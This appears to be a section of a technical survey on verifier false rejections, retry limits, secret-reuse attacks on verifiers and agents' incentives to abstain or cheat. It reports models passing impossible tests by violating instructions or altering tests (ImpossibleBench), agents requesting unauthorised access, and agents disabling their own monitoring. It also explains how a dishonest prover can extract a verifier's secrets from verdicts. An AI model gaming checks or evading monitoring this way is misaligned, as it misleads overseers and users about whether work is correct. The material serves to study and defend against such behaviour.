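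Most of the causes of these rejections are trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote stored answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so that any rejection had to be a mistake, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. For one common library in its default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Another checker crashed on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted all the rest, so an operator who recorded the crashes as rejections would misdiagnose the fault.

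Nobody has proved any of these checkers sound, and Xin showed that one of them is not. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the right number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the right number was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers it judged, but that average doesn't show the cutoff, which any model could exploit. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

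#### What false rejections do to training

A common training method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces whatever distinguishes the accepted attempts from the rejected ones. If the checker rejects every attempt, the model learns nothing from that question. Xu and colleagues gave a model eight attempts per question. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts on about 50% of the questions, while the language-model judges rejected all eight on only 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the model gave at least one right answer but learned nothing from it. These tend to be hard questions, which the model can learn the most from.

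Both groups tried to fix this by having a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. For Huang and colleagues, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and added 26% to the training time. Training for longer did not close the gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that the same fix raised Xu and colleagues' final score from 51.8 to 54.5. However, a learned verifier can accept wrong answers that the rules would have rejected.

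Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. If the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

$$J=1-(\text{false-acceptance rate})-(\text{false-rejection rate}).$$

A false-rejection rate of 14% with no false acceptances leaves 86% of the signal. For the same $J$, false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. In one reported coding experiment, a model scored 20.8 with perfect verdicts. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The formula is only a rough guide to real checkers, because their errors depend on the format of the answer and so are not random.

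### Tests that reject working code

Software benchmarks usually judge a program by running tests on it. Tests cover a limited number of cases, so they are not strictly sound. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a code change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Tests can also reject working programs by checking for details that nobody asked for.

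OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. These figures are shares of tasks rather than false-rejection rates, because a faulty test may reject one correct solution and accept another. The best result had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for much of the remaining 19%.

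OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports an audit of all 731 public tasks in a second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Overly strict tests were one of four main causes, so false rejections explain only part of these figures. The best models still passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers were right, at least 14% of all tasks were broken but passed anyway.

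Tests that AI models write can be stricter still. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model wrote extra tests to keep wrong code from passing. In 61.9% of cases the new tests were defective and rejected the benchmark's own reference solution. Running a test suite on a solution known to be right is an easy way to check for this fault before using the suite.

### Code that comes with a proof

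Dafny, Lean and Verus (a similar tool for Rust programs) are meant to give the strict guarantee. They accept a program only if they can prove that it meets its specification.

To catch every wrong program, verifiers such as Dafny also reject correct programs that come with too little explanation. Suppose a program adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, and its specification requires the result to be $n(n+1)/2$. Dafny has to prove this for every $n$, so it cannot just run the loop. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that the total after $i$ passes is $i(i+1)/2$. Dafny rejects the program until the programmer adds this line, then accepts the same code. By Rice's theorem, no tool can supply the missing explanation in every case.

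Shu and colleagues report pass rates for GPT-5.6 models on such tasks. These runs included general study notes, but none drawn from earlier proof attempts:

| Task | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Lean cases in the enlarged Merlin-Bench (16) | 71% | 33% |
| Dafny cases in the enlarged Merlin-Bench (16) | 48% | 48% |
| AlgoVeri, classical algorithms in Dafny | 84% | 74% |

The failure rates on these tasks are upper limits on the rate of false rejection. On AlgoVeri, 16% of Sol's submissions failed, but some of those programs may have been wrong. Finding out how many were right would require checking the rejected programs by other means, as Xu and colleagues did with rejected mathematics answers.

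Sometimes the task is faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some of the formal statements were empty, so proving them meant nothing. Others were impossible to prove, so any model would fail, however good.

### Translating a question into logic

An operator who wants a sound verifier for questions in ordinary language can have a model translate each question and answer into a formal statement, then run a proof checker on it. The system is not strictly sound, because the translation may be wrong.

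A translation error can also cause a false rejection. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since $0^3+0^3=0^3$, the formal statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but will reject every attempt to prove it, even though the original theorem is true.

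Gupta and Joshi report one measurement of a complete system of this kind, JURY-RL. It takes a model's most frequent answer to a mathematics question, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it confirmed were wrong, although Lean checked every proof. Models trained with its rewards did almost as well as models trained with an answer key. In one comparison, their average scores on nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56, respectively. If the system were used to screen answers before they reached a user, it would let through far more errors than people would expect among proved answers.

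Such a system can reject some right answers to stop more wrong ones, for example by requiring several translations to agree. If each translation is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, three translations are all right only 73% of the time. The system would then reject many right answers, but a wrong translation would pass only if all three made the same mistake. Extra translations help less with an ambiguous sentence, which a model may misread the same way every time. Precision would rise, but the system would still have no bound that holds for every input.

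### A missing proof is not a rejection

About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena. There is no sign that a verifier examined and rejected the others, so the remaining share of about 55% should not be read as a false-rejection rate. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formal versions were still incomplete.

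In other cases the definitions may be missing. Mathlib does not yet cover all of mathematics. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code just to be stated in Lean. A correct paper in such a field can go years without a formal proof.

The distinction disappears if an operator accepts only results that have a formal proof. Someone who accepted only the papers with Lean code would have held back roughly 400, including the three that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error and every correct result among the rest. Nobody knows how many of the 400 are correct, so nobody can calculate a false-rejection rate for this rule.

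Even a finished proof can fail verification if the verifier lacks the resources to check it. Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof. Anthropic then provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the same code compiled there.

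## What an operator should do with a rejection

When the verifier rejects an answer, the operator can:

1. let the model try again from the beginning,
2. keep the answer and ask the model for another proof of it,
3. use a fallback, such as a slower method or a safe default,
4. send the case to a person or to a second sound verifier, or
5. release the answer anyway.

Releasing the rejected answer gives up the verifier's protection. The other options can preserve it, but each has a drawback, and some add a little risk.

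### Trying again

The soundness error $s$ limits the risk of a single attempt. If the verifier makes fresh random choices each time and the prover gets $k$ attempts, then

$$\Pr[\text{a wrong answer passes at least once}]\ \le\ 1-(1-s)^k\ \le\ ks.$$

With $s=0.01$ and 50 attempts, the limit is about 39%. In the Merlin-Bench protocols with several rounds, $s$ is below $2^{-23}$, so the limit is about 1 in 8,000 after 1,000 attempts and 11% after a million.

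An operator who wants to allow $k$ attempts without raising the total risk can use a verifier with a soundness error $k$ times smaller. In the graph protocol, where each round halves a liar's chance of passing, ten more rounds offset the risk from 1,000 attempts. If the soundness error $s$ is zero, retries add no risk and are limited only by the resources they use.

Whether retries help depends on how the model's failures are spread over the inputs. The divisor network that Amit and colleagues trained on plain transcripts had a verifiability of about 60%. If such a model has a 60% chance of success on every input, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99% of the time. If it always succeeds on 60% of inputs and never on the rest, five attempts do no better than one. An operator can tell how the failures are spread by running the model several times on a sample of inputs and checking whether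 the same ones keep failing. A model that always chooses its most probable next token will give the same output each time, so the operator has to add some randomness or change the prompt.

Most models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that on 90% of inputs, the model always gives the right answer, but each attempt has a 50% chance of being rejected for a faulty proof. On the other 10%, the model gives only wrong answers, and the verifier accepts 1% of them. After ten rejections in a row, there is a 99% chance that the input belongs to the second group. An eleventh attempt is then about twice as likely to produce an accepted wrong answer as an accepted right answer.

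The best limit on retries therefore depends on how much harm an error does. The table scores an accepted right answer as 1 and no answer as 0, with no penalty for computing time.

| Cost of an accepted wrong answer | Best number of attempts, $s=1\%$ | Best number of attempts, $s=2^{-23}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 26 |
| 4 | 7 | 24 |
| 100 | 3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16 |

In the bottom row with $s=1\%$, even the first attempt loses on average. It gains 0.45 from right answers and loses 1 from wrong ones, so the operator should not use the model for this task.

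### Evidence on retry limits

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real data. They had language models write programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and retry until a program passed the benchmark's own tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

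The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. They also found that some weaker models could never catch up with GPT-4o by retrying, because even their programs that passed the tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

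Those models are long out of date, but the ceiling does not depend on their age. If an attempt passes with probability $A$, and is wrong but still passes with probability $b$, then retrying until something passes produces a wrong answer with probability $b/A$, however many attempts the operator allows. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses this result to analyse tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, and a check costs a tenth as much as a call to the model. With a perfect verifier, the model finishes the task without error, and the calls and checks together cost as much as 44 calls on average. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of right steps and 1% of wrong ones, about 1.1% of accepted steps are wrong, and the whole task fails at most 22% of the time.

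An acceptance that comes after many rejections deserves less trust. In a mathematics test reported in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined answers that a verifier had accepted. They found a higher share of wrong answers for problems that had taken more attempts, and language models acting as judges underestimated that share. If 1% of wrong answers pass and only one attempt in 50 passes, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. An operator with an imperfect verifier should therefore record how many attempts came before each acceptance.

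Retries on one question also use computing time that could go to others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares finishing each question before starting the next with moving on and leaving unsolved questions for later. Moving on solved more questions over a range of budgets, even when the verifier made mistakes. At intermediate budgets, false acceptances narrowed the gap by raising the score of the first method, which could abandon hard questions sooner, and lowering the score of the second.

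More checking can be a better use of the budget than more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the ceiling to model how to divide a budget, with a small pilot to estimate how strongly errors are correlated. It also cites a 2025 result for verifiers that write out their reasoning, in which the best use of ten times the computing power was to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often.

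Proof checkers are not subject to the ceiling because they accept no wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues note that false rejections then matter less, since the model can keep trying until a proof passes. False rejections remain a problem when the verifier accepts no proof of a right answer. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice, but it is easy to cause by accident, as with the divisor verifier that rejects negative coefficients. If a verifier fails many attempts in a row on answers the operator knows to be right, the operator has reason to inspect it.

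### Another proof, another verifier or a person

Asking for a new proof of the same answer makes sense when most rejected answers are right, as with the divisor network trained on plain transcripts, where 97% were. It helps less with the annotated network, where about 65% were right, because a new proof can't correct a wrong answer. If the equation test fails, the operator should ask for new coefficients, but if the division test fails, the answer itself is wrong and the operator should ask for a new one.

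A second sound verifier can help if it accepts proofs that the first one rejects. If the operator releases any answer that at least one of them accepts, the combined soundness error is at most the sum of the two errors, so two verifiers with errors of $2^{-23}$ each have a combined error of at most $2^{-22}$. But this rule makes bugs more dangerous, because an attacker needs a bug in only one of the two programs. For example, an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. But Lean's own kernel accepted that file, so an operator who ran nanoda only after a rejection would not have used it to check the file.

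Some operators have several imperfect verifiers at different prices. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) treats choosing among them as a bandit problem. The method consults one verifier per answer, sees only that verifier's score, and must learn over time which verifiers are worth their price. It aims to keep the rates of false acceptance and false rejection below set targets. These rates are measured over many answers, so meeting the targets does not guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one.

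A person who receives a rejected case can either work out the answer independently, as a fallback, or read the rejected answer and decide whether it looks right. In the second role, the person is another verifier with an unknown soundness error, so an answer they approve no longer has the first verifier's guarantee.

Staff time also limits this option. If an operator handles 10,000 questions a day and each review takes ten minutes, a 4% rejection rate means 67 hours of review a day. The network trained on plain transcripts had a 39.7% rejection rate, which would mean 662 hours.

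### Releasing the answer anyway

Ignoring rejections can be worse than using a fallback, even when most rejections are false. Suppose 3% of rejected answers are wrong, releasing a wrong answer causes a loss of 1,000, and using the fallback causes a loss of 10. Releasing a rejected answer then causes an average loss of 30, three times the loss from the fallback.

In general, if a share $w$ of rejected answers is wrong, release is cheaper on average only when

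$$w\ <\ \frac{\text{cost of the fallback}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

In this example the threshold is 1%. The comparison is a form of Chow's rule, which covers classifiers with a fixed penalty for abstaining, like Kalai and Kanade's. The rule is to abstain whenever the expected loss from the best guess exceeds that penalty.

If the loss from an error were only 100, the threshold would be 10%. The average loss from releasing a rejected answer would then be 3 for the divisor network trained on plain transcripts, 5 after reinforcement learning and 35 for the annotated network. An operator following the rule would release rejected answers from the two networks that are worse at proving their answers, because their rejections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

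But if an operator releases every rejected answer, users receive wrong answers as often as they would with no verifier, which is 1.2% of the time for the network trained on plain transcripts. The operator no longer has a guarantee for every input, only an average over the inputs used to measure $w$. On an input that the model always gets wrong, users receive a wrong answer every time.

That average can be far off for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the model answers 90% of them wrongly and gives right answers and proves them on another 2%, with a soundness error of zero. About 92% of the rejected answers are then wrong. If each error carries a loss of 100, releasing a rejected answer has an expected loss of 92 instead of 3, while the fallback's loss is still 10. An attacker can do even more damage by sending only inputs on which the model is wrong.

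With a reliable fallback, by contrast, the attacker can only force the operator to use the fallback. Kalai and Kanade prove a similar limit for their learner, even when an adversary sees the training data and replaces some of the test inputs. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of 0.01, replacing a tenth of the inputs adds at most 0.001 to the limit on average loss.

Releasing rejected answers is also hard to justify on familiar inputs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rejected answers are wrong, an operator would have to check about 300 of them by other means and find no errors. Changing the model, its prompt or its users could invalidate that result. And if a single error could be catastrophic, no one can reliably estimate the harm, so the rule gives no useful threshold.

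A more cautious operator can release the rejected answer but mark it as unproved. The guarantee then still holds for every answer marked as proved, and users who can check an unproved answer themselves may find it useful. This works only if the mark stays with the answer. If a program reads the answer but ignores the mark, the effect is the same as releasing the answer unmarked.

### What a verdict reveals

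The formula for retries assumes that a prover learns nothing useful from a rejection. That can fail if the verifier reuses secret choices.

Suppose a proof has 20 pairs of entries, and the verifier checks one entry from each pair, chosen in advance, at random and in secret. In a proof of a false claim, either the first or the second entry of every pair must be false, so the proof passes with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

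A dishonest prover can get around this by submitting a proof of a true claim with only the first entry of the first pair spoiled. If the verifier rejects the proof, it must be checking that entry; otherwise it must be checking the other one. After 20 such proofs, one for each pair, the prover knows all the choices. It can then put its false entries in the positions that the verifier never checks, and its false claims pass every time. By the formula for retries, the risk after 21 attempts would be only about 1 in 50,000. An operator who looked only for wrong answers would notice nothing during the first 20 attempts, because the claims in them are all true.

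Cryptographers encountered this problem in schemes where a weak computer (the client) hands a calculation to a stronger one (the worker). *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) describes a scheme in which the client prepares once for a given function and can then check the results for many inputs with little computation. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan point out in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2010) that this scheme, and others in which the client has a secret key, remain sound only until the worker learns of a rejection. The client must either hide its verdicts or repeat the preparation after each rejection, and the preparation can take as much work as the calculation itself.

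A simple scheme from Chung and colleagues shows why a client's secrets stop protecting it once the worker learns them. The client works out the answer to one random test input in advance. It then sends the worker the test input and the real one in random order, and accepts the real answer only if the test answer is right. If both inputs come from the same distribution, a worker that falsifies one answer goes undetected with probability 1/2. Once the worker knows which input is the test, it can answer that one correctly and lie about every other. More test inputs reduce the initial risk, but the client still can't reuse them once the worker can recognize them.

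Later schemes removed the weakness. Chung and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the preparation so that it could be repeated after a rejection. They also designed a version that keeps working without stopping to repeat it, but this version accepts right answers reliably only if errors are infrequent, so it would be a poor fit for a model that often fails to prove its answers. Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein (2011), in *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs*, built a scheme with "robust soundness", which holds even if the worker learns every earlier verdict. Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro (2014), in *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, included the same requirement in their security definition for calculations on encrypted data.

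Related work studies proofs that only the holder of a secret key can check. In *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH*, Quach, Rothblum and Wichs (2022) distinguish one-time schemes, which are sound for a single proof, from reusable schemes, which stay sound even when the prover tests many proofs and sees the verdicts. They built a reusable scheme for every problem in NP from a standard cryptographic assumption. Ghosal, Komargodski and Waters (2025) did the same from different assumptions in *Reusable Designated Verifier NIZK from Lossy Trapdoor Functions*.

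The lecture slides *Zero-Knowledge and/or Succinct Proofs or Arguments* describe one property that makes a scheme reusable. Each possible proof either always passes or almost never passes, whatever the verifier's secret choices. The prover can therefore predict nearly every verdict and learns almost nothing from seeing it. Lean and the divisor verifier are an extreme case because they have no secrets and anyone can run them.

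Fresh randomness also solves the problem. In the graph protocol, the verifier flips new coins in every round, so knowing the old ones does not help a liar. In the 20-pair example, choosing new entries to check after each proof arrives would keep the risk at one in a million per attempt.

If an operator has to reuse a secret, hiding the verdict is difficult, because the prover can infer from a request for another attempt that the last one failed. The operator can avoid this by collecting a fixed number of proofs every time, say five, and using the first that passes. This takes five times as much computing, and the operator must also hide whether it used the answer.

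### How much an error message should tell the prover

An explanation is more useful to an honest prover than a bare rejection. If the divisor verifier reports that $2\cdot212-159$ is 265, not 53, the model can locate its arithmetic error. A dishonest prover could have calculated the same thing without the report. This is also true of a proof checker's report of which step failed, so operators of public verifiers without secrets lose nothing by giving full explanations.

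In the example with 20 pairs, the prover could spoil the first entry of every pair and submit the proof once. A message listing the failed pairs would then reveal all 20 secret choices, which would take 20 attempts to learn from verdicts alone. The verifier can safely publish its choices after giving its verdict if it draws new ones for each proof.

Explanations are riskier when the verifier has gaps. If a message shows which hidden test a program failed, the model can add a special case for that test without fixing the fault. Even bare verdicts help an attacker search for mistakes in a learned verifier. If one in a million of an attacker's wrong answers passes, and the attacker can submit 1,000 per second, the search takes about 17 minutes on average. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, the attacker can then reuse that answer indefinitely. Limiting attempts and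 returning only "rejected" both slow the search, but they also give honest provers less help, so more right answers remain unproved.

### Designing the fallback

A fallback has to work on every input that the verifier might reject, including unfamiliar ones. For any input $x$,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong output on }x]\ \le\ s+\Pr[\text{fallback is wrong on }x].$$

If the fallback for rejected answers is another trained model with no verifier, the system as a whole has only an average-case guarantee. For greatest common divisors, Euclid's method is an ideal fallback because it is right on every pair. For many questions, returning "no answer" is an acceptable fallback.

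When a controller's action is rejected, a machine in motion needs a safe fallback. Control engineers use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller that nobody can verify. When the monitor can no longer confirm that the controller's next action is safe, it hands control to a simpler, verified controller. The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the machine safe. If the monitor runs out of time, the system must treat that as a rejection too.

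Suppose a vehicle drives at up to 20 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the vehicle can travel another 10 metres before the next check, so the monitor must reject any plan that would bring it within 50 metres of an obstacle. Some of those plans are safe, because the main controller would have braked in time. Checking every tenth of a second reduces the distance to 42 metres, and stronger backup braking reduces it further, so both changes let the monitor accept more of the safe plans.

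Each rejection interrupts the machine's work. If a delivery robot makes one plan per second and stops for ten seconds after each rejection, it moves 71% of the time at a rejection rate of 4% and 99% of the time at a rate of 0.1%.

Slow fallbacks have a similar effect on services that answer questions. If the model and verifier take one second and the fallback takes another 100, a rejection rate of 4% raises the average to five seconds. An attacker who sends only inputs whose answers the model cannot prove would raise it to 101 seconds. The operator therefore has to provide enough fallback capacity for a surge in rejections, or limit how much any one user can use.

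The delays may also fall unevenly. If most rejections concern the same group of users, that group will routinely get slower service. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstaining can be unfair to some people, though it can also reduce errors for groups that the training data covers poorly. They recommend collecting representative data instead of relying on abstention.

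## How rejections shape what models do

An operator's response to a rejection also affects the model. In training, it determines which behaviour the model learns. In use, it matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps and can react to a rejection.

If the verifier is sound, a model gains almost nothing by arguing harder for a wrong answer, because the answer passes with probability at most $s$. But this guarantee holds only if the verifier has the right task statement, applies the right tests and actually runs. A model whose training rewards acceptance may therefore try to change one of these conditions instead of the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

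### When an honest refusal pays

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses $p$ points for a wrong one, and earns $r$ points for honestly reporting that it cannot prove an answer. If its chance of being right is $q$, answering earns $q-(1-q)p$ on average. The model should therefore answer only if

$$q\ >\ \frac{r+p}{1+p}.$$

With $p=r=0$, the model should always answer, since even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is better than not answering. With $p=3$ and $r=0$, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

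When a verifier decides the score, $q$ is the chance that it accepts the answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, but the verifier rejects 21% of its right answers, as it did for the divisor network after Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback. The chance of acceptance is then about 71%. With $p=3$ and $r=0$, the model should abstain even though its answer is very probably right. False rejections can therefore teach a model to abstain too often, and they also slow its training.

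The same calculation applies to workarounds. Suppose a workaround earns 1 point if it succeeds, which happens with probability $w$, and loses $p$ points if the operator catches it. An honest refusal is then the better choice whenever $w$ is below $(r+p)/(1+p)$, which is 0.6 when $p=1$ and $r=0.2$.

Honest attempts and workarounds have the same threshold, so an operator who raises $r$ to discourage workarounds also discourages honest attempts. With $p=1$ and $r=0.2$, a model with a 55% chance of finding a valid proof should not try. The operator can avoid this by setting different penalties for failed proofs and detected workarounds. With a sound verifier, a failed proof wastes computing time but almost never leads to a wrong answer reaching the user, so it needs little or no penalty. If a failed proof has no penalty, a detected workaround has a penalty of 9, and an honest refusal earns 0.2,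 then an honest attempt is worthwhile above a 20% chance of success, but a workaround only above 92%.

The operator can also let the model refuse after a rejection and still collect $r$. An honest attempt then earns $q+(1-q)r$, which is more than $r$ for every $q$ above zero, so the model should always try before it refuses. If the soundness error is above zero, the model also gains slightly by submitting answers it knows are wrong. With $s=1\%$ and $r=0.2$, subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each rejection removes that gain.

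### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks in effect set both $p$ and $r$ to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response to such scoring, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

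Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. A model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few benchmarks for invented facts can offset this, and propose changing the main benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 3 points for $t=0.75$ and 9 for $t=0.9$.

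Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a more cautious method, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, caution reduced errors but also accuracy, so an accuracy leaderboard would have counted it as a step backwards. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved the score of every model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At a penalty of 0, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

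The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the cautious method, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty is therefore not enough to make it abstain as often as it should.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

If a verifier accepts no proof of the right answer, the model can only refuse or look for a workaround. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) puts models in this position by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. It either changes one expected result or adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. Each of the two versions has 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 faults in real software from SWE-bench.

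The prompt included instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. A program can pass only by violating the written task or these instructions, so the pass rate directly measures workarounds. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that install software. If a task has no valid solution, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

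GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On the short problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally passed more often, although two newer Claude models passed less often than an older one. Workarounds were more common on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain them.

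Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions on the tasks with conflicting tests:

| Change | Model | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

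Before the last change, a model that reported a flawed test still had to keep working and received feedback on each failed submission. With the new option, it could end the run by sending a fixed phrase. This reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly. However, the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so operators should test it on the model they plan to use.

Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them kept ordinary performance high and prevented some workarounds. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, the model least affected by permission to stop.

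Detection was less reliable. Two Claude models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of workarounds on the short problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. If the operator catches 42% and the penalty is 1, a workaround earns more on average than a refusal that earns nothing, and slightly less than one that earns 0.2. With a penalty of 9, it would earn far less than either refusal. *ImpossibleBench* did not train models with such penalties, so the case for them rests on arithmetic. It also assumes that detection stays as good once models have a reason to avoid it.

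### Agents that cannot finish a task

Agents also get stuck when the tests are sound but something else blocks them. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from 102 solvable software repairs and added one of twelve obstacles, such as files the agent could not change. They ran eight models for up to 80 steps per task, for a total of 19,371 runs. Six of the obstacles required outside help, and for each one they defined what an agent had to observe to know that it needed help.

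In 98.6% of runs with these six obstacles, the agent gathered enough evidence to stop, on average within eight steps. It usually continued anyway. Some agents then asked for access they hadn't been given or tried to weaken the tests. Every such unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

They then gave the agents a tool that sends a report to a human and ends the run, along with instructions on when to use it:

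| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used up all 80 steps or hit another limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe request after enough evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents could already stop honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so the gain came from making the request for help explicit. The tool and the instructions changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

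The results also differed widely between models. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of these runs and accounted for 24 of the 29 runs in which such requests persisted. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs. For that model, the researchers wrote a simple program that detects signs of an obstacle and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a request got the obstacle removed, the agent could continue, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks with no obstacle, the reminders made no significant difference.

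Giving agents an easy way to ask for help can also make them give up too soon. Some of the twelve obstacles disappeared after one or two failed attempts. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help before the obstacle disappeared and submitted no repair. Terra's success rate on tasks it could have finished alone fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. This supports requiring agents to try the permitted remedies before asking for help.

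The requests are also not always useful to the people who receive them. A language-model judge rated 74.1% of the reports as sufficient to act on. Nearly all of them named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. A form with fields for finished work, remaining work and unverified changes would address this.

An operator can also watch for repeated denials by the system. In the restricted environments of *Permission Denied* (2026), about a third of trials ran into at least one block. Trials that hit the block on network access averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for trials blocked from operations that needed higher privileges. Counting denials is easy and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its progress.

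### Training a model to abstain

Tools and instructions change the behaviour of a finished model. Training can instead reward abstention directly, but small changes in the reward can have large effects. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical questions with four options. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know":

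| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains | Qwen right | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 55.7% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 48.0% | 10.3% |

In the first row, a blind guess among four options reaches the break-even confidence, so abstaining gains nothing. In the last row, 82% of the answers Qwen gave were right, up from 61% in the first, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by about 13 percentage points. Granite stopped answering altogether, which earned it 0.3 points per question, while answering everything would have earned about zero. It could have earned even more by answering only the questions it was likely to get right. The test set had only about 100 questions, which makes the smaller differences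 unreliable but can't explain a rise from 7% to 100%.

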